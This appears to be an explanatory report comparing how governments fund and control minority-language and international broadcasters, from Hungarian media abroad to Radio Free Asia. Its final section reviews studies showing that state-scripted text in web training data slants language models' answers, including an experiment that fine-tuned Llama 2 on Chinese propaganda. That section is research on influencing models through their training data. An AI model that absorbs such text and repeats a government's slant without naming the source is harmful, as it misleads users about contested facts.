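### Hungarian media abroad

More than a million ethnic Hungarians live in Romania, most of them in Transylvania, and a smaller community lives in Vojvodina in northern Serbia. Viktor Orbán's government, in power in Hungary from 2010 until 2026, offered them citizenship and a vote in Hungarian elections, and paid for much of their media.

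Most of the money in Vojvodina, and more than half of it in Transylvania, came through the Bethlen Gábor Fund, a state body. Székely (2026) obtained documents on the fund's individual grants from July 2025 to April 2026 and reported on them in *20 milliárd forintot szórt ki a Bethlen Gábor Alap*. An organisation submitted a request with an itemised budget, the fund checked the paperwork, and officials in the Prime Minister's Office decided. There was no open competition and no fixed limit on the total. The grants to organisations abroad covered basic costs such as wages, fuel and even sewage charges, so an editor who relies on them has little freedom to displease the foreign prime minister's officials who approve them.

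#### Transylvania

The Transylvanian Media Space Association received 12.6 billion forints (about €34 million) between 2017 and 2026. It got 2 billion of that one month before the April 2026 election, according to Népszava's *Kilenc év alatt több mint 12 milliárd forintnyi közpénz jutott* (2026), which draws on documents obtained by the Hungarian television channel RTL. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, said the government had distributed most of the money through secret resolutions.

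The association began in 2013 as a small cultural body with one opinion website. Bursa's *Before losing the elections, Orban paid 5 million euros* describes how it grew. In 2015 Orbán fell out with Lajos Simicska, a businessman whose company owned many of the region's Hungarian newspapers, and the company ran into financial trouble. The association used Hungarian state money to buy a publisher, then hired journalists from the failing newspapers. At its peak it ran about 30 outlets and was the largest Hungarian-language media group in Romania.

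In January 2023 the group suspended its printed editions and laid off about 70% of its staff. In July Áron Györfi, whom the Hungarian press linked to a leading figure in pro-government media, replaced its managers, and substantial funding resumed immediately afterwards. Any editor would have inferred from this sequence what the funder expected, though the group may just have needed new management.

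Documents obtained by RTL give more direct evidence about content. RTL's *„Dollármédiáról” is képeztek újságírókat Erdélyben magyar közpénzből* (2026) reports that the association trained journalists to carry the messages of Fidesz, Orbán's party. The title refers to "dollar media", the party's name for outlets with American funding. It is less clear how many people the messages reached. *Two-a-penny* (Sipos, 2021) found the group's reports to its funder vague about audiences and circulation.

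More than 83% of the votes from Romania's Hungarians went to Fidesz in 2026, according to *Magyar Signals Shake-Up Of Orban-Era Networks Beyond Hungary's Borders* (Loustau, 2026). The media may have contributed, but so did gratitude for citizenship. Churches and the main minority party also received Hungarian money and supported Orbán. Tamás Kiss, a researcher quoted by Bursa, says many Hungarians in Romania know more about politics in Hungary than in Bucharest. This is a loss for people who pay Romanian taxes and depend on Romanian hospitals, whatever they think of Orbán. Independent Hungarian-language sites existed in Transylvania, but none had comparable public funding.

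#### Vojvodina

Pannon RTV, a television and radio company in the Serbian city of Subotica, received more than 4.8 billion forints from the fund between 2018 and 2026. The publisher of the newspaper *Magyar Szó* received 1.9 billion. The fund told RTL that it had distributed the money lawfully and not on political grounds, according to Népszava's *Nyolc év alatt csaknem hétmilliárd forint közpénz jutott* (2026).

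On 26 November 2026 Pannon RTV's staff apologised to the public and admitted to political influence, censorship and self-censorship in earlier years, as Vajdaság MA's *A sajtószabadságnak ára van* (2026) reports. István Bodzsoni, a former director, has since confirmed that the Alliance of Vojvodina Hungarians, the community's main party, put political pressure on the company during his time there. The party's leader, Bálint Pásztor, denies giving instructions.

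Journalists seldom confess to censorship, so this is strong evidence. But it calls for some caution because the staff apologised seven months after Orbán's defeat, when their money was running out and a new government in Budapest wanted to hear about the old one's abuses. Bodzsoni and Pásztor could both be telling the truth, because a party that helps secure a company's income can influence its news without giving an instruction.

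Pannon RTV's supporters have a good case for keeping it. No commercial station would send a reporter to a village's Hungarian school, and during the pandemic the company helped organise remote lessons in Hungarian. *Magyar Szó* and local websites also publish news in Hungarian, but several of them depended on the same fund.

#### After the election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 with a two-thirds majority. Magyar promised the communities abroad the same funding as before, under a cleaner system. In June the responsible minister, Zoltán Tarr, said the government would pay grants already awarded, according to Maszol's *Tarr Zoltán* (2026). But according to Szabadság's *Átvilágításra várva* (2026), the government also began a review going back five years, and in some cases ten, and payments were late. In October Tarr said support for Transylvania would continue, with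 an emphasis on community projects, culture and language.

Pannon RTV's grant from Hungary is expected to fall from €2.3 million to about €600,000, according to Vajdaság MA's *Jelentősen csökkenhet a Pannon RTV magyarországi támogatása* (2026). The company said it could operate in its present form only until 15 December, and some employees expect 90 to 100 redundancies. Talks on 4 December ended without agreement on interim funding or a new director. The Hungarian National Council, an elected body of Serbia's Hungarian minority, chooses the director.

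The new government has good reasons to look closely at this spending. Within about half an hour of Pannon RTV's apology, Magyar commented that Hungarian taxpayers and Vojvodina's Hungarians perhaps deserved to know the details (Vajdaság MA, *Magyar Péter szinte azonnal reagált a Pannon RTV Facebook-bejegyzésére*, 2026). But the station still depends on decisions in Budapest, and its editors would now have a reason to please the new prime minister. On 30 November the majority on a Hungarian parliamentary committee called for professional criteria and transparent use of the money, which would reduce that dependence if the government adopts them.

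### Radio Free Asia

Congress set up Radio Free Asia (RFA) in the 1990s to broadcast news to countries without a free press. Its Uyghur and Tibetan services have had almost no competition inside China except state media. Foreign stations and exile websites exist, but China jams broadcasts and blocks sites. According to RedTech, RFA says it reaches about 60 million people in China each week, though nobody can properly survey listeners in Xinjiang or Tibet.

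#### How the firewall worked

RFA is a private nonprofit company, so its journalists are not government employees. Congress funds it through a grant from a federal body, the US Agency for Global Media. The law requires officials to respect the broadcasters' professional independence, a rule American journalists call the firewall. The agency can check how RFA spends its grant, but officials may not tell editors what to report.

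The firewall came under strain in 2020, when Michael Pack, the agency's head under President Trump, dismissed the heads of several networks, including RFA's Bay Fang. A federal judge later barred Pack from interfering in editorial decisions at Voice of America, another broadcaster under the agency. Congress then required the agency's head to get a bipartisan advisory board's agreement before replacing a network's head. Fang returned to RFA in 2021.

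Whether RFA speaks for Washington is less clear than the law suggests. In a letter about its funding, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) described RFA's mandate as advancing American strategic interests through fact-based journalism. China's government calls RFA propaganda. The choice of countries and languages certainly reflects American policy, but RFA's Uyghur reporters did valuable original work, including some of the first reports on the mass detention camps in Xinjiang. That reporting rarely embarrassed the American government, though, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if RFA's reporting did.

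#### The cuts and the return

In March 2025 Trump ordered the agency to reduce its activities to the legal minimum. Kari Lake, whom Trump had appointed to run it, ended the grants to RFA and its sister networks, alleging waste of taxpayers' money and anti-Trump bias, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The allegation of bias concerned content, which the firewall was meant to protect. But the firewall governed editorial decisions, and Lake could end the grants without changing any report. A judge ordered the agency to restore the funding in April, but an appeals court put that order on hold in May.

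RFA laid off 80% of its staff in the United States and stopped publishing on 31 October 2025. According to the Democrats' letter, Beijing meanwhile added radio frequencies to reach the Uyghur and Tibetan audiences that RFA had served. Gulchehra Hoja, one of the Uyghur service's best-known journalists, said the closure had brought "deep despair" (JURIST's *Rights group urges US Congress to restore Radio Free Asia Uyghur service*).

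Congress brought RFA back through a bipartisan spending law that Trump signed in February 2026 and that included $653 million for the agency, according to Briefly's *Radio Free Asia resumes broadcasts to China after Trump cuts*. On 17 February Fang announced that broadcasts in Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur had resumed, using transmitters hired from private companies. AsiaNews' *Radio Free Asia broadcasts again in Mandarin, Tibetan, and Uyghur* (2026) notes that one of the first reports was about the forced labour of prisoners' children in Xinjiang. The service had therefore kept its independence in China coverage, but it returned with far fewer people, and its money still depends on a yearly vote and on the agency's willingness to pay it out.

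### How governments gained control

The governments that controlled these services usually started by appointing sympathetic managers. This works because such managers seldom need orders, and it leaves little evidence of interference. It is also one of the few steps that outsiders can see early. Valencia and Galicia both debated their new appointment rules in public, long before anyone could measure an effect on the news.

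Managers then need staff who will not object. The SABC used whippings and arbitrary dismissal, while TVG's employees describe temporary contracts and unwelcome transfers. The milder methods are easier to defend because a broadcaster can always give a financial or organisational reason for them. A series of transfers that affects only critics is much harder to explain than a single transfer, which proves nothing on its own.

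Written direction comes later, if at all. The SABC's supervisors sent out scripts, Canal Nou's staff received instructions about the metro crash, and the Transylvanian group ran courses. Such documents are the best proof of control, but self-censorship, which Pannon RTV's staff also admitted to, leaves no documents.

Governments also acted against rival sources in the same language. Turkey prosecuted journalists and closed their outlets, Valencia fined the people who relayed TV3, and Hungary paid for the takeover of a struggling newspaper group. Removing rivals matters more in a small language, which may have only one or two.

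The role of money varied more. Hungary rewarded loyal outlets with grants, and Valencia let its broadcaster build up debts that later gave the government a reason to close it. The SABC and TRT received licence fees or similar charges, but their governments still controlled them through appointments. The law protected RFA's appointments and newsroom, so stopping its grant was the quickest way to silence it.

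## What separates independent services from mouthpieces

The source of a broadcaster's money is a poor guide to its independence. How its leaders are chosen and how free the press is in the country that pays are better guides, but both have exceptions. British ministers appoint most of S4C's board but don't steer its news, and Valencia's government used Canal Nou as a mouthpiece even though Spain had a free press.

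### Seven kinds of state media

State Media Monitor, which classes S4C and Whakaata Māori as independent, has a scale for comparing services as different as these. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sets out three tests:

1. *Funding.* Do government subsidies and state advertising make up at least half of the budget?
2. *Ownership and governance.* Does the government own most of the outlet, or appoint most of its board on political grounds?
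3. *Editorial control.* Do the government or its allies prevent journalists from making their own editorial decisions?

The results give seven classes.

| Class | Government funding | Government ownership or governance | Government editorial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | yes | yes | yes |
| Captured public | no | yes | yes |
| Captured private | no | no | yes |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | yes | yes | no |
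| Independent, state-funded | yes | no | no |
| Independent, state-managed | no | yes | no |
| Independent public | no | no | no |

State Media Monitor classes S4C as "independent, state-managed" because a minister appoints most of its board and because it treats a licence fee as public money, not a government subsidy.

Because the tests are separate, the scale can describe control that does not depend on money. Its creator, Marius Dragomir, pointed out in a Review of Democracy interview, *For a Democracy, It Is Vital to Be Able to Tell Facts* (2022), that some outlets have no editorial independence even though the state does not finance them. But three yes-or-no tests have eight possible results, and the scale has only seven classes. It has no class for an outlet that a government pays for and controls without formally owning or managing it, which fairly describes the Hungarian-language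 media group in Transylvania. The nearest class is "captured private".

Editorial control is the hardest of the three to judge. The best evidence is a law or official statement that makes an outlet a propaganda unit, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *State Media Monitor Methodology*. Without either, researchers rely on news and academic reports, which are scarcer for small services, then on interviews and, in some places, content analysis.

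State Media Monitor's *Global Findings 2021* (2021) reports that nearly 80% of 546 state media companies in 151 countries lacked independence.

### Fourteen services compared

The next table uses State Media Monitor's classification for S4C. The other classes come from applying the three tests to the facts in the last three sections.

| Service | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Class | Outcome |
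|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4C (Wales) | UK households | a UK minister, for most of the board | independent, state-managed | independent, with deep cuts after 2010 |
| RTR (Romansh) | Swiss households and companies | its parent broadcaster | independent public | independent |
| APTN (Canada) | cable and satellite subscribers | its own Indigenous board | independent public | independent, with shrinking income |
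| Sámi services | Nordic taxpayers | their parent broadcasters | independent, type varies | independent |
| Whakaata Māori | New Zealand's government | a Māori body, for four of seven seats | independent, state-funded | independent, with an unstable budget |
| TG4 (Ireland) | Ireland's government | the government, for ten of twelve seats | independent, state-funded and state-managed | independent |
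| BBC Alba | Scotland's government and UK households | the UK regulator, with Scottish ministers' approval, and the BBC | independent, state-funded | independent, with many repeats |
| Radio Free Asia | the US Congress | its own board | independent, state-funded | independent, but silent for over three months |
| Radio Bantu | listeners and advertisers | a board that the government appointed | captured public | mouthpiece |
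| TRT Kurdî | the public, through special charges | Turkey's president | captured public | mouthpiece |
| Canal Nou (Valencia) | the regional government and lenders | the regional government | state-controlled | mouthpiece, closed in 2013 |
| TVG (Galicia) | mainly the regional government | the regional government and its majority | state-controlled, if its staff are right | disputed |
| À Punt (Valencia) | the regional government | the regional parliament's majority, if wider agreement fails | unclear | too early to judge |
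| Hungarian-language media abroad | mainly Hungary's government | allies of its ruling party | captured private | mouthpieces until 2026 |

A crude way to compare the three explanations is to turn each into a rule and count its mistakes. This comparison excludes À Punt and assumes that TVG's staff are right, which leaves thirteen services.

- *Money.* The rule that fees bring independence and government grants bring control fails for at least six services. Radio Bantu and TRT Kurdî had fee-like income and became mouthpieces, while Whakaata Māori, TG4, BBC Alba and Radio Free Asia took government money and stayed independent.
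- *Appointments.* The rule that a service becomes a mouthpiece if the government picks most of its leaders fails for three: S4C, TG4 and the Hungarian-language media, whose funder needed no formal power of appointment.
- *Press freedom.* The rule that a service is independent if the paying country has a free press fails for two, Canal Nou and TVG.

The difference between two mistakes and three is meaningless in such a small, non-random group. The comparison also unfairly favors press freedom, because press freedom indexes partly reflect how governments treat public broadcasters. The result for money is much firmer, since there are several exceptions in each direction.

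### A study of 36 broadcasters

Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, compared 36 national broadcasters in democracies, counting those of Italy and France twice because their laws had changed. Nobody can directly count every political decision in a newsroom. Hanretty instead adapted a measure from research on central banks, which depends on how often the chief executive changes:

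$$\text{independence} = 1 - \frac{T + V}{2}$$

Here $T$ is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays, and $V$ is the share of changes of government followed by a new chief executive within six months. If chief executives stay four years on average, and half of all changes of government are followed by a new chief executive within six months, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

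Switzerland's national broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96, and Bulgarian television lowest, at 0.27. The broadcasters that run the Romansh and Sámi services, or supply news to S4C, BBC Alba and TG4, all scored between 0.86 and 0.96. This fits the idea that a strong parent or partner protects a small service.

Hanretty then considered two possible causes of the scores. The first was legal protection, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A law scores well if it gives leaders long terms, makes them hard to dismiss and limits the ways politicians can reward or punish the broadcaster. A licence fee that rises automatically counts for more than a yearly grant. The second was the size of the market for news, measured by newspaper circulation in 1975. Hanretty reasoned that a large market produces journalists with shared professional standards, and that politicians gain little from replacing one such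 journalist with another.

These two causes and a correction for inflated circulation in communist countries together explained about 54% of the variation in independence. Going from the weakest law in the study (0.15) to the strongest (0.82) is associated with a rise in independence of about 0.28, roughly the gap between South Africa's SABC (0.59) and Ireland's RTÉ (0.88). The distance between political parties and the partisanship of the civil service made no clear difference.

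The result for legal protection is uncertain. When Hanretty kept party differences and civil-service partisanship in the model, the effect of legal protection fell from 0.41 to 0.32 and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.087). The measure also cannot distinguish a chief executive who resists every government from one who obeys them all, since both may keep the job for decades. Piet Meyer, who chaired the SABC for 21 years under apartheid, would have looked very secure by such a measure. The score for Italy's broadcaster, Rai, fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a reform, even though Hanretty's own history of Rai shows that the reform weakened the parties' control over hiring.

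The importance of the news market is discouraging for small languages, because they seldom support several newspapers. Their journalists may be able to adopt professional standards from journalism in the dominant language, as Welsh-language journalists at the BBC presumably do.

#### Who should choose the board

Many reformers want parliaments to appoint broadcasters' boards because several parties then have to agree. Hanretty tested this approach by counting, at six broadcasters, the board members who had stood for a party, worked for one or come from a closely allied organisation. On average, such people made up 41% of boards that parliaments mostly chose and 32% of those that governments mostly chose. In Italy and Denmark, parties shared out the seats. British ministers often appointed their opponents' supporters. Of 22 politically active people whom Conservative governments appointed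 to the BBC's board, eleven had supported Labour and eight the Conservatives.

The difference is statistically significant, but the test counted each board in each year as a separate observation, even though the same people sat for years and the evidence comes from only six broadcasters. Members with partisan backgrounds are also not necessarily obedient, and a board of political rivals may resist a government better than a board of quiet loyalists. Still, the finding helps explain how S4C can be independent even though a minister appoints its board, and why letting parliament choose the board did not guarantee independence in Valencia.

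#### The power of the purse

Hanretty also checked whether governments in Britain, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Italy had raised or cut the licence fee to reward or punish a broadcaster. He found little sign of it and concluded that control of money mattered little in his cases. But all five countries had a licence fee, so the comparison cannot show whether a yearly grant is a greater threat to independence. He also excluded services aimed at other countries, such as Radio Free Asia, which lost its funding after officials accused it of bias.

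### Funding and democracy in 33 countries

In *Funding Democracy*, Neff and Pickard (2021) studied whether countries with strong public media tend to have healthy democracies. They compared 33 countries, using data mostly from 2018 and 2019, and measured democratic health with the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 index. Public media spending per person, adjusted for local prices, ranged from $1.72 in India to $182.47 in Denmark.

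| Compared with the democracy index | Correlation (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Total funding of public media per person | 0.75 |
| National income per person | 0.73 |
| Public media's share of the television audience | 0.38 |
| Share of public media's income from public sources | 0.18 |

The amount of media funding is closely associated with democracy, while the mix of public and commercial money is only weakly associated with it. But national income predicts democracy almost as well as media funding does. A rich country such as Norway can afford both good television and good courts, so the association between funding and democracy may partly reflect wealth.

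Neff and Pickard also recorded whether each country had five legal arrangements: a licence fee or equivalent, funding set for several years at a time, a legally independent institution, supervisors separate from managers, and appointments that no single politician controls. Together, these explained about half of the variation in the index. Only multi-year funding had a clear link of its own with the overall score.

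This is weaker evidence for multi-year budgets than it seems. Only seven of the 33 countries had them: Norway, Iceland, Sweden, Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. All seven are rich, long-established democracies that would probably have scored well anyway, and the calculation did not adjust for national income.

Neff and Pickard acknowledge that their method cannot show causes, and they suggest that good media and good government support each other in a "virtuous circle". They measured the health of democracies, not the independence of newsrooms, and chose their countries partly to exclude government mouthpieces. Their study is therefore much better evidence that democracies can fund public media generously without becoming despotic than that a particular arrangement keeps a newsroom independent.

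### Do the rules make any difference?

One objection to both studies is that politicians who respect journalists may write protective laws and also leave journalists alone, in which case the laws themselves have no effect. Hanretty recognised this problem, which is worst in countries where a disciplined party can pass a new law quickly. He replied that governments had rarely weakened their broadcasters' protection, and that most legal changes had reduced politicians' power.

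Events soon weakened that reply. A 2006 Spanish law required two thirds of the lower house to agree on the head of the national broadcaster, RTVE, and Hanretty expected this to make RTVE considerably more independent. In 2012 a new government decreed that an absolute majority could choose the head if two thirds could not agree. Britain removed S4C's funding formula in 2011, and Valencia and Galicia have since rewritten their appointment rules.

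However, these examples also suggest that the rules have some effect. S4C's old formula protected it until ministers had publicly taken a new law through Parliament. They would not have bothered if they could already do as they liked. Legal protection seems to delay interference and make it visible, but rarely to stop a government that controls parliament and is willing to take the blame.

### Four broadcasters under one constitution

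Spain offers a partial test, because its regions share a constitution, national courts and a national press. Regional parliaments set up the Basque, Catalan, Galician and Valencian broadcasters between 1982 and 1984. According to Azurmendi, each took in more than €120 million in 2011. She cites another researcher, who concluded that Spain's regional broadcasters all had "really fragile control mechanisms", because members of their supervisory bodies usually belonged to the parties that had nominated them.

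National press freedom does not settle the matter, because the four broadcasters shared it and still turned out differently. Canal Nou was plainly the worst. TVG's staff describe steady manipulation, which their managers dispute. Parties opposed to Catalan independence say that the Catalan channel, TV3, favours the pro-independence side, and electoral authorities have more than once found that it broke neutrality rules during campaigns. Opponents of the Basque Nationalist Party, which has led the region for most of the period since 1980, make similar complaints about the Basque broadcaster, EITB. But neither TV3 nor EITB has a well-known episode as bad as Canal Nou's coverage of the metro crash.

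One plausible reason is the number of parties in power. The Popular Party held an absolute majority in Valencia from 1999 to 2015 and has had one in Galicia since 2009. Governing parties in the Basque Country, and in Catalonia since 1995, have needed partners, and a partner can object if the news favors one party. Partners who agree on a big question, such as independence, may not object to slanted coverage of it.

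This explanation is based on four broadcasters, and their regions differ in many other ways, including wealth and how many people use the language. But national press freedom cannot explain differences within one country, so something at the regional level must also matter.

### A European law on public media

The European Media Freedom Act makes it harder for a single government to change the rules, because no member state can repeal it alone. Article 5, which has applied since 8 August 2025, requires governments to ensure that public media are "editorially and functionally independent", as quoted in JURIST's *Press freedom group calls for strengthening independent public media*. It also calls for open appointment procedures, limits on early dismissal, and adequate, predictable funding.

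Just before the article took effect, a Reporters Without Borders survey found political pressure on public media in more than half of member states, according to Agence Europe's *Public media are under political pressure*. Liberties, a network of civil-liberties groups, found that most of the 22 member states it examined had since stalled in putting the Act into practice. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026) is more positive, citing a European Commission report that several countries are reforming how they run and fund public media. Campaigners have reason to stress failures and the Commission to stress progress, but both accounts could be true of laws still in draft.

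A Belgian case shows that a legal right can exist without anyone to enforce it. The regulator for French-speaking Belgium received complaints about a minister's comments on the public broadcaster RTBF. It could not investigate them under the European Media Freedom Act because the legislation giving it that job was unfinished, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission checking compliance with EU media freedom law*.

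Hungary's public broadcaster suspended its programmes for a few hours in 2026 to air an apology, but the change of government is a more likely cause than the Act. A better test of the Act will come when a government with a secure majority wants to remove an inconvenient director whom the Act protects.

### Trust and reach

A mouthpiece can have a large audience. In Neff and Pickard's data, government-run broadcasters in Botswana and Tunisia averaged 29.5% of television viewing, compared with 10.8% for a group that includes Canada, New Zealand, France and Spain. People watch or listen to what is available, and Radio Bantu's listeners had few other stations in their own languages.

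*How do Nonspeakers View Minority Language Media?* (Willis, 2024) found that sport attracts nonspeakers to the Basque, Catalan and Galician channels, as it does to the Welsh and Gaelic ones. The Catalan channel TV3 had the rights to Barcelona's football matches for years, but its appeal still depended heavily on language. In a 2010 survey, 69.4% of people who usually spoke Catalan named it as their favourite channel, compared with 7.1% of those who usually spoke Spanish. The survey measured preference, so it does not show how many people in either group believed the channel's news.

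Independent services do not automatically win trust either. Hanretty collected national polls in which only 42% of British respondents thought the BBC was independent of the government, even though its independence score was 0.89. The figures were 38% for the Danish broadcaster and 35% for the Canadian one. In an older Italian poll, only 4.1% considered Rai to be outside politics. The broadcasters rank in the same order on Hanretty's scores, which mildly supports the scores, although the polls asked different questions in different years.

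There is much less evidence about the smaller services. The survey in which most Kurdish respondents distrusted TRT Kurdî's news is unusual because it asked a minority directly about trust. No comparable survey seems to cover Welsh, Irish, Gaelic or Māori viewers, so we don't know whether they trust their channels more because the channels are independent.

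## How government-controlled media reaches AI answers

Most respondents to the survey about TRT Kurdî, a government television channel, distrusted it. People who distrust a channel can turn it off, but they may not recognise its account of events when a chatbot repeats it, because the answer often names no source. Language models "separate the message from the messenger", as the sociologist Brandon Stewart puts it in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

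A government's view can enter an answer by four routes:

- *Training text.* The model learns from pages that state media published, or from other sites' copies of them.
- *Retrieval.* The model looks up state media pages when someone asks a question.
- *Post-training.* The developer teaches the model which answers to give and which questions to refuse, perhaps because the law requires it.
- *State ownership or funding.* A government pays for the model and can set its purpose.

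A government can influence models through training text and retrieval without dealing with an AI company. Small languages are more exposed to this because few publishers supply their text.

### Six studies of training text

Stewart belongs to a team that has studied training text in unusual detail. Its paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports six studies, five of them about China.

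Researchers began with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had shaped. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They looked for the same runs of words in 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, a free collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

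OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so for the second study the team tested what their models had memorised. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state's articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This suggests that the models were probably trained on such articles.

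The third study was an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had learned from little Chinese text. The team gave copies of the model extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, on the same subjects and dates
- random web pages

The researchers then put each copy through ordinary English post-training and asked it 144 questions about China. When questioned in Chinese, a copy trained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about the government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy. The slant also spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters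 with Chinese.

In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, unlabelled and translated into one language. In 75.3% of the pairs about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government. On other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time, as they would by chance. Answers from GPT-4o and two Claude models, judged by an AI model, showed the same pattern, and the larger models showed it more strongly. The fifth study found similar results with real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

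The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The team asked roughly 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and an AI model judged which answer was more favourable to the country. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be. In the freest countries, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly less critical.

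#### What the studies can prove

Only the training experiment shows that state-scripted text causes a slant, and it used a small model and training text that the researchers chose. Ordinary English post-training didn't remove the slant. The comparisons between Chinese and English show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. Even without a script, Chinese writers may describe their government more favourably than English writers do, and censors remove much of the criticism that others write.

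The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from free ones in wealth, how much people write online and what they dare to write. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results. That seems right, because the experiment demonstrates a mechanism and the other studies find the effects it should produce. But nobody outside the companies can say how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media.

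China is not one of the 37 countries, so the audit did not test Uyghur or Tibetan. The team expects this kind of influence to be strongest in languages with little training text that people speak mainly in one country, and Uyghur and Tibetan both fit that description. The same mechanism can also be useful. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, the team found signs that public health bodies influence models too, and most parents would want a model to repeat their own country's official schedule.

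#### Newer models

The team tested models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced. Messing, a co-author, reran three of the studies on current models and found the same patterns. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

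The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, but they completed more of the ordinary web phrases too. Larger models memorise more text of all kinds, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the newer models learned from a higher proportion of propaganda.

### How much text comes from state media

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, published in October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues searched the FineWeb and FineWeb2 collections of web text for articles from the websites of outlets listed by State Media Monitor. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, including many small languages. They also reduced State Media Monitor's seven classes to two, controlled and independent.

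| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Zulu | 4.5% | 100% |
| Tibetan | 4.4% | 97.9% |
| Welsh | 3.8% | 0% |
| Catalan | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| Irish | 1.6% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

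Russia and China publish a great deal of state media, but so many other people write in Russian and Chinese that it makes up only a small share of the text in those languages. The whole collection has only about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so a few official websites can supply a large part of them.

#### An unplanned return on broadcasting subsidies

The figures for Māori, Gaelic, Welsh and Irish show that past spending on broadcasting now supplies text for AI. New Zealand's governments paid for Māori news so that people could watch, hear and read it. About 11,400 pages from the country's state media are now in a collection that any developer can use to train a model in Māori, all from outlets that State Media Monitor classes as independent.

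These pages are probably more valuable than you would expect from their 6.8% share. Much of the text in many small languages comes from religious sites and Wikipedia, while journalists write about hospitals, courts and floods in the language people use now. The count also leaves out most broadcasts, since radio and television programmes enter a text collection only if someone publishes a transcript.

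State media text in Hausa depends on other countries' subsidies. Nearly all of it comes from independent outlets, presumably foreign ones such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle. Nigeria's own state media contributed only 323 pages in languages other than English. If Britain or Germany closed its Hausa service to save money, listeners would lose a source of news and AI developers would lose a source of text.

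#### Caveats about the Uyghur figure

Outlets labelled as controlled supply about a tenth of all Uyghur web text (58.5% of the 17.8% that comes from state media), but the data do not establish how much Uyghur web text is Chinese propaganda. About 41% of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets with no label. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 it moved the US-funded services, including Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The paper does not break down the Uyghur pages by outlet, so the controlled pages could include Radio Free Asia's reports on the detention camps as well as Beijing's denials. The same problem affects the Tibetan figure.

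The two-way split is crude elsewhere too. It puts every South African outlet in the audit in the same category as Belarus's state television, although South Africa has a much freer press. The figures are most reliable as a measure of how much each language depends on text that governments paid for or influenced.

### When independent publishers block crawlers

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages into collections such as Common Crawl. Many publishers now block them, often because they don't want AI companies to use their journalism for free. State-controlled outlets rarely block them, because their owners want as many readers as possible and don't depend on subscriptions.

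Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled, and again from 2024, because the number of independent pages fell sharply while the number of controlled pages changed much less. With State Media Monitor's labels for 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%, so relabelling the American services explains only part of the increase. Controlled and independent state media together still make up only about 0.2% of English pages, so the effect on an English model is probably small.

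Blocking could matter much more in a small language. In Amharic, state media supply 6.5% of pages, and about 44 of every 100 of those pages come from controlled outlets. If three quarters of the 56 independent pages disappeared, 14 would remain, and the controlled share would rise from 44% to 76% even if governments published nothing new.

The figures for small languages cover pages crawled up to mid-2024, so they miss most of the recent blocking. The BBC, which publishes in Welsh, Gaelic and Hausa, said in 2023 that it had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl. It has a good reason to block them in English, where its journalism is valuable and AI companies can afford to pay for it. Nobody is likely to pay much for the Hausa text, and blocking crawlers there mainly leaves future models with worse sources.

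### Filtering out propaganda

A developer can also remove state media from the training text. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages, including Latvian, Irish and Maltese. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps Tilde used against Russian propaganda.

They first excluded blacklisted websites, including those that Latvia's media regulator had restricted for spreading propaganda or false information. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of hostility to Ukraine and the West, as one would expect if state text is copied as widely in Russia as in China. They therefore used software to sort documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about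 5% of the Russian documents.

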